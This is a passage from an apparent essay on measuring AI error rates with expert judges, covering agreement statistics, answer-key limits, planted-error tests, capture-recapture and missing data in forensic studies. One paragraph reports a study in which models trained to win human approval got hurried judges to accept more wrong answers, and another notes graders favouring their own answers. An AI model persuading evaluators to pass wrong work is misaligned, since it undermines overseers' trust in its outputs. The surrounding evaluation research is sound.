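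Cohen's kappa, the statistic that critics of the firearms studies used, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the splits are even, each judge flags 5.5% of answers and passes 94.5%. Two judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would agree 0.055² + 0.945² = 89.6% of the time, so

κ = (0.910 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.13

Beyond chance, then, these judges barely agree on which answers are wrong.

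Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, observed disagreement is 9% and expected disagreement is 10.4%, so alpha is also 0.13. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of judges and when some verdicts are missing. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements. If judges rate questions as easy, medium or hard and the distances between ratings are squared, a split between easy and hard counts four times as much as one between easy and medium. Weighted kappa does the same for pairs of judges.

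Like kappa, alpha is low even for accurate judges when one verdict is rare, so some researchers add an adjusted kappa, PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. In the example PABAK is 0.82, but this only restates the 91% agreement on another scale. Publishing the counts (both flagged, both passed, and each kind of split) is better because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

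### How much experts agree about AI answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), five language models, all small or old by now, answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten judged the same 200 questions. Averaged over pairs of physicians, agreement ranged from 80.1% to 89.1% across the five models, and mean kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

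Percent agreement and kappa can differ on which set of verdicts shows more agreement. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was 0.62 for the small model and 0.66 for the large one. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked nearly everything wrong would often have agreed by chance. The figures also leave out abstentions. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so agreement on hard questions describes only the physicians who felt able to judge.

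Experts can also reach a majority on most questions while agreeing only weakly overall. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts read 24 papers on whether a virus resembling a mouse tumor virus causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts per paper answered the same multiple-choice questions. At least two chose the same option in 310 of 336 instances (92%), but alpha was only 0.34. The researchers designed their own measures to use instead of alpha, because a single changed response can alter alpha a lot when there are only three experts.

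The 92% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three people always produce a majority when there are two options, and would produce one 62.5% of the time if they chose at random among four. However, the experts directly contradicted each other in only four instances (1.2%), such as when one concluded that a paper supported a cancer link and another that it refuted one. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether a sample was large enough. On questions that allowed several choices, experts picked opposing options such as "appropriate" and "inappropriate" methodology so often that the researchers attributed this to the format and dropped the questions.

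HealthBench physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, that implies a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.37. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that is a modest standard. In the later *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians write and repeatedly adjudicate the grading criteria for each example over three phases, which should reduce disagreement about thresholds and wording. OpenAI chose the examples in this version partly because they were difficult for its models at the time, so error rates on the two versions are not comparable.

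In GDPval, also from OpenAI, experts judge which of two pieces of work is better. Its first version has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a spreadsheet (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared work by AI models and human professionals without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average. A verdict H is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, so it is 0.5 when one expert calls a tie and the other has a preference.

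By this measure the experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, though alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered verdicts. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, random graders agree half the time. The experts are then about 21 points above chance, and the automated grader is about 16 points above it. The experts also considered style and format, so some of their disagreement is a matter of taste, and a loss does not mean the model made an error.

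Experts judging the same answers can agree much more on one criterion than on another. In the Indian maternal health study, weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for the quality of communication. A study that reports agreement should therefore report it for the judgment used to calculate its error rate.

### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Agreement between experts is evidence of accuracy if they make independent errors on right-or-wrong verdicts. In that case, two experts who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of answers, and two who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5%. But two experts who learned the same mistaken rule will agree every time they apply it. Experts in one field may share errors because they learned from the same textbooks and teachers, and because in a study they see the same incomplete information.

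When experts disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer, a biopsy can show who was right. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained image classifiers of five designs for *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) and found 823 skin images that all of them got wrong. There would have been at most three such images if the classifiers' errors had been unrelated. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every classifier had got right.

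The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 152 of the hard images, and it was wrong on 107 of them (70%). They missed all 14 cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The majority was wrong 34% of the time on the control images. Poor image quality explains some of the shared failures, since the dermatologists complained that 18 images were blurred or otherwise poor. Labeling errors probably explain few of them, because biopsies had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard-image labels that Cino and colleagues could trace.

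These dermatologists would not necessarily have accepted all the classifiers' wrong answers. A judge who mistakes a cancer for a wart will still correctly reject the answer "mole". A wrong answer is most likely to be accepted when the judge and the AI system make the same mistake. Shared mistakes may be one reason automated graders favor their own answers. In the German study, four of five models graded their own answers more leniently than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

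Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it sets a lower limit on the judges' errors. If two judges disagree on a share d of the answers, their average error rate is at least d/2. On HealthBench, the physicians' average error rate is therefore at least about 11%, assuming that each criterion has a correct verdict. Agreement sets no upper limit, since judges who never disagree could both be wrong about everything.

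### Can an AI system be shown to beat its judges?

A raw score against one expert's answers cannot show that an AI outperforms that expert, because every disagreement counts as an error by the AI. Suppose an expert answers a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 85% right, and her answers become the key. A perfect system would have a measured error rate of 15%, because it would be marked wrong on every question she got wrong.

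If the answer key was written by an expert who is right 85% of the time, a perfect system will score only 85%, but it can still beat a human who takes the same test. When each question has two possible answers, a second expert who is also right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will match the key on only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the questions. The second expert will score higher if the two experts tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are exactly the same, the second expert will score 100% and seem to beat the perfect system.

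A fair comparison therefore tests the AI and a human against the same kind of answer key. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician's verdicts with the majority verdict of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.71. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten. This kind of comparison requires a record of which expert gave which verdict. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had to reconstruct that record from a public dataset and could use only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 were harder than the cases it left out.

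Uncertain answer keys can also make a weak AI look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used chest X-rays to study this. Five radiologists set the answer key by majority vote, and three others were scored against it. The three matched the key 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two. The radiologists were more than 20 points ahead of two leading AI models at spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers on the unanimous X-rays, but slightly behind on the disputed ones. Averaging over all the X-rays hides most of the radiologists' lead.

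Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among experts. This is good advice as long as readers don't treat the results on unanimous cases as results for the whole test, because those cases are mostly the easy ones and the experts can all be wrong about them.

Panels raise the limit on a perfect system's score. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

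0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

A perfect system's score would then rise from 80% to 89.6%. Shared mistakes reduce the benefit. Suppose every judge misjudges the same 10% of answers, makes independent errors on the rest, and is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise that above 90%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

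It is also possible to estimate a system's accuracy from judges who are worse than the system. Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, begins with how often judges agree. If each is right with probability c and otherwise picks one of the N − 1 wrong options at random, two judges agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²/(N − 1)

In Lehner's example, with four options and 33% agreement, c is 0.5. Bayes' rule then turns the verdicts on each question into a probability for each option. If the leading option has probability g of being correct, a system with accuracy s should choose it with probability gs + (1 − g)(1 − s)/(N − 1), so the rate at which the system chooses it gives an estimate of s.

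In Lehner's simulations, three judges were each right 60% of the time on 5,000 five-option questions. Their kappa was only 0.25, but the accuracy estimates for a system that was right 90% of the time still clustered around 90%. With 50 questions and judges who were right 40% of the time, the estimates were nearly useless. When Lehner made some questions harder and some wrong options more tempting, the method tended to underestimate the accuracy of very accurate systems.

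The method still relies on judges being more likely to agree on the truth than on any particular mistake. If most of the dermatologists had mistaken a cancer for the same harmless growth, the method would have treated their diagnosis as probably correct and counted a system's correct answer as an error.

The surest way to avoid the limit is to use answers known independently of the judges. BrainBench could show that language models outperformed neuroscientists because completed experiments supplied the answers. The limit also matters less when judges assess reasoning instead of comparing answers with their own, since a mathematician can often recognize a valid proof that she would never have found. The Decoder reports that answers from o3 and GPT-4.1, both now old models, scored higher on HealthBench than answers written by physicians, even though physicians helped write the criteria.

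### Turning several verdicts into one

Most studies need a single verdict on each answer. A majority vote is cheap and keeps the judges independent, but it is poorly suited to errors that are hard to find. Suppose each of three judges independently catches 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones:

| Rule | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 5% |
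| Majority of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% |

The majority rule removes most false alarms but catches few additional errors. If one referee finds a gap in a proof and two overlook it, the majority accepts a flawed proof. A better approach is to treat a flag from any judge as a reason to look again, and to show the specific objection to the other judges.

Discussion lets the judge who found the gap point it out. This works well for slips, because people usually accept a demonstrated mistake, but when nobody can demonstrate the answer, the most confident or senior person may prevail. Lehner cites research finding that, on many tasks, teams are not much more accurate than a randomly chosen member. Organizers should therefore collect independent verdicts before discussion and keep them afterwards, so readers can see how many changed.

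A senior adjudicator is quicker than a discussion, but the results then depend heavily on one person. In the German study, two physicians judged each of the 3,600 questions outside the shared set, and a tenth physician voted when they disagreed about an answer. The tenth physician decided 2,537 of 18,000 verdicts (14%), and another physician with a different threshold could have decided many of them differently. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is just one more expert's opinion. That is true when the adjudicator sees only what the first judges saw, as in the German study. An adjudicator who reads their reasons, checks the sources and redoes the calculation adds evidence as well as a vote. In First Proof, the method of adjudication hardly mattered because neither of the splits the editors described was between a pass and a fail.

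Evaluators can also keep the full range of expert opinion instead of reducing it to one label per case, as studies usually do. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using skin cases for which each dermatologist had listed several possible diagnoses. They estimated how probable each condition was, given all the opinions and the uncertainty about them. They then drew many plausible sets of probabilities and scored the AI against each, which gave an average score and showed how uncertain it was. They found that the usual single-label method severely overestimated performance, and that scores could change by several percentage points.

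A mistake in the answer key lowers the score of a system that gets the case right and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake. An imperfect key can therefore make a system look worse or better than it is, depending on how closely the system's errors resemble the experts' errors.

Keeping the spread of expert judgments is most useful when the field itself is divided. If six of ten pediatricians accept the advice to alternate the two drugs, readers need to know about that division, though it doesn't mean the advice has a 60% chance of being right. But the spread also includes disagreement caused by experts' careless mistakes and ambiguous questions, so organizers should correct those first.

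## Errors that expert judges miss or wrongly report

When every judge misses the same error, their verdicts don't reveal it. To learn how often this happens, evaluators can test judges on answers already known to be right or wrong, or use the overlap between the judges' findings to infer how many errors they all missed.

### From the observed error rate to the true one

A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the judge rightly flags Se × p of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − Sp)(1 − p) of them. The observed error rate q is the sum:

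q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

A judge who catches 60% of wrong answers and passes 95% of correct ones would produce these figures, all as shares of the whole set:

| True error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 11% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 18.0% | 3.5% | 21.5% |

This judge overstates the error rate when errors are rare and understates it when they are common. If 2% of answers contain an error, four in five of the judge's flags are false alarms. If about 11% do, the misses and false alarms cancel out, so the observed rate is right even though the judge gives the wrong verdict on about 9% of the answers.

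Judges with different sensitivity and specificity will report different error rates for the same material. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, while two automated graders found errors in 43 and 36. The physicians flagged more faults in clinical reasoning and fewer in communication than the automated graders did. We can't tell which figure is closest to the true number without knowing each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

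An evaluator who knows both can solve the equation for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978. For the judge in the table, an observed rate of 21.5% gives a corrected rate of (0.215 − 0.05)/0.55 = 30%.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags have no relation to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. For the judge in the table, each percentage point of error in q becomes 1.8 points of error in p.

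Uncertainty about the judge's accuracy is often a bigger problem than uncertainty about q, the share of answers the judge flags. Suppose a judge caught 12 of 20 known wrong answers and passed 38 of 40 known correct ones, then flagged 10% of the answers being evaluated. The corrected error rate is 9.1%. One more false alarm among the 40 correct answers would have made it 4.8%, and one fewer would have made it 13.0%. When errors are rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity, the share of correct answers the judge passes. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points requires about 450 known correct answers.

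*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated an automated grader's specificity on one catalog from three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction gives a negative result whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents' work. In one part of the data the grader flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags.

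A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's sensitivity on 70 items and its specificity on 94. It then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers under study and drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity consistent with those small samples, and took the interval from the spread of the results. This method still assumes that the judge does as well on the real items as on the test items, which is doubtful when the test items contain made-up errors.

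### How many planted errors people find

A planted error is a mistake that researchers insert to see whether judges find it. Some of the largest tests come from medical publishing. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on two of the eight on average. None found more than five, and 16% found none.

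In a later trial at the same journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomized 607 reviewers to different kinds of training or to none (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found on average 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, about 30%. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on review quality, though the confidence interval was wide.

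These detection rates are per error. The rate per paper was much higher in the 1998 trial, where 84% of reviewers found at least one weakness, which may be enough for an editor to reject a paper. The Rogan-Gladen correction must therefore use a sensitivity measured for the same unit as the error rate. The per-error figure is more relevant to a short AI answer, which may contain only one mistake. A judge with a one-in-four chance of catching that mistake would pass three quarters of such answers.

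Reviewers may also notice more errors than they report. A reviewer in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that their review had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more on request. A study that counts only reported errors would score this reviewer at three out of eight. Evaluators who want a full list have to ask for one and pay reviewers for the time it takes.

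Detection rates vary widely in more recent studies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, collects results for human readers. In one planted-error study, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of errors. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words found between 42% and 92% of them, averaging 61.8%. Missing words are easier to find because the surrounding sentence often reveals the gap, whereas a reader can notice a missing symptom only by knowing what the patient said.

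*EduPanel* (2026) replaced some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos with wrong ones and tested whether experts checking the ratings would notice. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They missed nearly half of the largest errors even though their task, accepting or disputing a specific rating, was narrower than a journal reviewer's.

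Some AI systems now do well on similar tests. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), trained partly on code into which people had inserted bugs, caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best results were 71% of 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of 180 in machine-learning papers, while two open-weight models designed to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field. The best of these rates are well above those of the BMJ reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, so the studies don't show how much better the AI systems are.

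Most of these studies measured only sensitivity. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have caught most of the 100 errors. Some studies report precision, the share of flags that are right, which differs from specificity. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI research papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. Precision depends on how common errors are. The judge in the table above has a precision of 20% when 2% of answers are wrong and 84% when 30% are wrong, with the same specificity in both cases. To calculate specificity, a study must also count the correct items that the judge did not flag.

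### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Researchers who plant errors choose how hard the errors are to find, so the measured sensitivity partly reflects that choice. *EduPanel* would have reported a detection rate of 55% if it had planted only four-point errors, and 29% if it had planted only two-point errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded its planted errors by subtlety, which is better than reporting a single average, but an evaluator still can't tell from the grades how many real errors belong in each one. Litvak likewise warns that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

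Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones because they often contradict the rest of the document. Someone who changes a number in a table may forget to update the sentence that discusses it. An author who makes a real mistake usually keeps reasoning from it, so the rest of the text agrees with the error. But researchers may deliberately plant errors that are subtler than most real ones.

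Omissions may be especially hard to catch. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that readers have to recognize what is absent. People may not always find this harder, since the physicians in the planted-error study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. Even so, a test that plants only false statements can't measure how well a judge notices missing information.

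Studies of natural errors provide a partial check on the results from planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in randomized trials. That is slightly below the rates for planted errors at the BMJ, so the planted errors may have been reasonably realistic. People do much better on some natural errors. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

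Mathematicians sometimes post corrections to their own papers, which are another source of known natural errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. It tested an AI verifier on these papers and on AI-written proofs for competition problems. After eight runs, the verifier had found about 90% of the wrong steps in the competition proofs but only about 60% of the errors in the research papers. An evaluator who measured the verifier's sensitivity on competition proofs would badly overestimate its sensitivity on research papers.

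Even corrected errors are a biased sample, because they exclude errors that nobody has noticed, which are probably harder to find. The best test items for an AI evaluation are probably wrong answers that the system itself produced and that a biopsy, a computer check or a long expert review later exposed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of unseen errors without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose one judge finds 20 errors in a set of answers, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first judge found 10 of the second judge's 15 errors, so we estimate that the first judge catches two thirds of all errors. If 20 is two thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general,

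N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each judge found and m is the number they both found. Together the judges found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated five remain unseen. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the lists had shared eight errors instead of ten, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about ten unseen.

The formula assumes that the two judges find errors independently, but they usually don't, because some errors are easy for everyone. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each judge catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each judge will find about 20 errors, and about 16.4 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 24.4. Since the judges have found about 23.6 errors between them, this estimate implies that they missed about one, when they actually missed about 16.

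The estimate can also be too high. If one judge checks only calculations and the other checks only citations, they will share few errors even if each finds nearly everything in their own area. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two judges seldom invent the same error. If four of the first judge's 20 reports and three of the second judge's 15 were false, with none in common, the estimate should have been 16 × 12/10, or about 19, instead of 30. Someone has to confirm every reported error before the calculation.

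The two lists must also come from separate searches. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, humans marked 86, and 62 were on both lists. The formula gives about 105 substantive mistakes, only five more than the 100 on the two lists combined. But the humans were rating mistakes the AI had already found, so the overlap measures agreement about severity, not how many mistakes the AI missed. The same checker caught only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it caught the same share of the natural ones, the 60 papers contained about 440 mistakes.

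Calculations based on overlap between judges cannot count errors that every judge is certain to miss, such as the seven omissions in Litvak's test. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes by three AI medical scribes, reports the share of notes with at least one verified error. It describes this figure as an undercount because errors that the searches missed could not be verified. When dependence between judges is likely, a capture-recapture estimate is also best treated as a rough minimum for the number of errors, once someone has removed the false alarms.

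### The errors that First Proof's referees found

In First Proof's second batch, experts graded AI solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Barkallah and colleagues turned the referee reports into a benchmark that tests graders on real AI errors. They excluded one of the four systems, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. The remaining set had 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and an explanation.

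The benchmark measures sensitivity better than specificity because it has only three correct proofs. A grader that found no fault with any of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. Choosing solutions on which the referees agreed removed many borderline cases, so sensitivity may be lower on the full set.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the 24 errors as a complete list, which seems optimistic because a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to keep looking, as the BMJ reviewer's letter illustrates. The natural check would be capture-recapture, which estimates how many errors were missed from the overlap between referees' findings. GPT-5.5 recorded which referees had raised each error, but the paper gives only the merged total, so readers can't calculate the overlap. In Abouzaid and colleagues' summaries of the reports, all three referees spotted the theorem that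 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had invented for Problem 4, but that error was too obvious to indicate how often all three would find a subtle one.

The AI verifier can serve as a second judge instead. It uses GPT-5.5 to rewrite each proof as small, self-contained steps and check them one by one. A single run found 66% of the listed errors, about 16 of the 24, compared with 54% when the model checked the original proof directly. Its precision was 77%, so about five of the errors it reported matched nothing on the list. Barkallah and colleagues count these as false alarms. If all five were genuine, the referees would have found only 77% of the real errors that the AI found, and the estimated total would be 24/0.77, or about 31, seven more than the referees listed. The true number could be even higher if the referees and the AI tend to overlook the same mistakes. A specialist could narrow this range considerably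 by checking the five unmatched reports.

### What changes a judge's performance

None of the trials above varied how much time judges had, so they don't test most evaluators' assumption that judges with more time catch more errors. Reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without, and still missed about two thirds of the major errors. If a judge catches 60% of errors in an hour, a second hour might raise the total to 84% if the judge catches the remaining errors at the same rate, but it will add nothing if the judge doesn't know enough to recognize them. Extra time may do more to improve specificity. One First Proof referee questioned an unclear step that, on further analysis, followed immediately from a textbook formula. A hurried referee might have reported it as an error.

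Telling judges what to look for may help more than giving them more time. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online checklist tool detected inadequate reporting in clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did. A checklist suits reporting requirements because someone can list in advance everything a paper should contain, but nobody can list every way a proof might fail.

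Fluent writing can hide errors from judges. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win human approval and then had people with limited time judge the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Those models are old and the judges were not specialists. First Proof's referees did better in at least one case, when they rejected a clearly written solution to Problem 8 that supported its most important step with only a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations. They also passed several correct proofs that were badly written. But a fluent error that all the referees missed would not appear in their reports, so these cases cannot establish how often fluent writing hides errors.

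An AI critique can point a judge to an error, but it can also sway the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the automated grader's verdict, which pulls human labels towards that verdict and makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The *EduPanel* experts rarely changed their own ratings. They revised 17% when the AI was right and 21% when its rating was a planted error, and the study classed about a sixth of the revisions after planted errors as misdirected. The AI's advice therefore rarely harmed or improved the experts' ratings.

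In OpenAI's more encouraging experiments with CriticGPT, people working with the model wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. If judges use AI help, their sensitivity and specificity should be measured with it, since their unaided figures no longer apply. Judges who have all read the same critique are also less independent. They are likely to find the errors it mentions and miss the others, which makes a capture-recapture estimate of the number of errors far too low.

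Knowing that an AI wrote the answer could make a judge search harder or complain about harmless oddities. First Proof can't separate these effects because its referees knew that every solution came from an AI system. The trial by Godlee et al. gives indirect evidence, from papers by human authors. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found, but roughly halved their odds of recommending rejection (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). Knowing who wrote a paper may therefore change how severely judges treat its faults without changing how many they find. An evaluator could test for this by giving judges the same answers, attributed sometimes to an AI and sometimes to a person, and comparing the errors they report and the answers they fail.

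## Which experts take part and which answers go missing

Experts' measured accuracy reflects only the experts who took part and the items they answered. If error-prone experts don't take part, or if participants skip items they would get wrong, experts will look more accurate than they are. The most detailed evidence on both problems comes from forensic science, where two statisticians have tried to work out which experts and answers were missing from the published studies.

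### Volunteers and expert witnesses

In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2022) report that every black-box study they know of used volunteers, usually recruited through the mailing lists of professional associations. Some studies also restrict who may volunteer. The FBI/Ames firearms study accepted only qualified examiners who were doing casework, belonged to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, and worked in the firearms section of an accredited public laboratory. Courts do not require examiners to belong to the association or work for a public laboratory, and many private examiners testify.

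To see what difference this makes, Khan and Carriquiry searched a legal database for the résumés of expert witnesses and found 60 people with expertise in identifying firearms and tool marks. Of these, 63.3% were current members of the association and 65.0% worked for a public employer, but only 38.3% met both conditions. The study required both, so it would have excluded most of these witnesses. The database leans towards federal cases, so 38.3% is not an estimate for the whole country.

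The exclusions bias the error rate only if the excluded examiners would have done better or worse than the participants. Khan and Carriquiry think they would have done worse, since accredited laboratories must test their examiners' proficiency. They also cite a study of palm prints in which examiners employed outside the United States were 18.1% of the participants but made half of the false positives. This evidence is plausible but weak, because the study recorded only 12 false positives. Some private examiners may also be retired public examiners with long experience.

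Cuellar and her fellow statisticians hold that an unrepresentative sample alone makes a study unsound. Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) reply in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that a study with one such flaw can still contribute to a body of research that avoids the flaw overall. They agree that firearms research doesn't seem to have avoided it.

Researchers could at least invite a random sample of an association's members, which would show how many decline. Khan and Carriquiry also suggest sampling courts, listing each court's recent criminal cases, and identifying the experts who testified. They tried something similar in one state and found it difficult but possible.

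### Missing recruits and missing answers

Unit nonresponse occurs when someone agrees to take part and then returns nothing. Item nonresponse occurs when a participant answers some of the assigned items but not all. Khan and Carriquiry calculated both for the studies that had published enough information:

| Study | Unit nonresponse | Item nonresponse |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011) | 33.5% | 0.2% |
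| Cartridge cases (2014) | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| FBI/Ames, bullets | at least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| FBI/Ames, cartridge cases | at least 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Palm prints (2021) | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Shoe prints (2020) | 33.0% | 9.6% |

These item nonresponse rates count "inconclusive" as an answer. The fingerprint study's 0.2% excludes three examiners whose incomplete tests the researchers discarded, and including them raises the rate to 1.9%. The FBI/Ames figures cover all three rounds, and many examiners dropped out between rounds. In the first round, which produced the published error rates, item nonresponse was about 18%.

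Whether the gaps matter depends on why they arose. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following work that Donald Rubin published in 1976:

- Answers are missing completely at random if the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the examiner, the item or the answer, as when the post loses a parcel.
- They are missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on things the researchers observed.
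- They are not missing at random if blanks are more likely where the answer would have been wrong, even after the researchers allow for everything they observed.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such data can still distort a simple error rate. Suppose examiners in small laboratories make errors on 4% of items and those in large laboratories on 1%, and each group receives half of the items. The true rate is 2.5%. If the small laboratories return only half of their items, the raw rate falls to 2%. Researchers who recorded the size of each laboratory can correct this by giving the small laboratories' answers double weight. When answers are not missing at random, researchers cannot make such a correction from the answers alone.

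A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the share of assigned items that examiners would get wrong, a the share of those items that they answer, and b the share of the remaining items that they answer. The observed error rate is then

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If examiners answer the same share of the items they would get wrong as of those they would get right, the observed error rate equals the true one, however many answers are missing. If they answer 90% of the items they would get right but only 45% of those they would get wrong, the observed rate is about half the true one when errors are rare.

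Khan and Carriquiry checked whether examiners with characteristics linked to higher error rates also left more items blank in the palm-print study, where each examiner received 75 comparisons. The study had linked four characteristics to higher error rates: working outside the United States, working in an unaccredited laboratory, not being an active examiner, and having no formal training. Of 197 examiners with usable records, 49 left more than half of their items blank. Examiners working outside the United States made up 28.6% of those 49 but only about 19% of all 197. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4.9% of the time. For working in an unaccredited laboratory, the corresponding probability was 3.1%. The other two characteristics showed no relationship with blanks.

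Two of the four error-prone groups therefore seem to have skipped more items, but the evidence is weak. Neither result would pass the stricter 1.25% threshold that statisticians often use for four tests, and the two groups probably overlap. Khan and Carriquiry also note that examiners rated 910 of the comparisons they answered "very easy" and only 545 "very difficult". If the test had contained equal numbers of easy and hard items, this would suggest that examiners skipped hard ones, but the researchers declined to release information about the unanswered comparisons.

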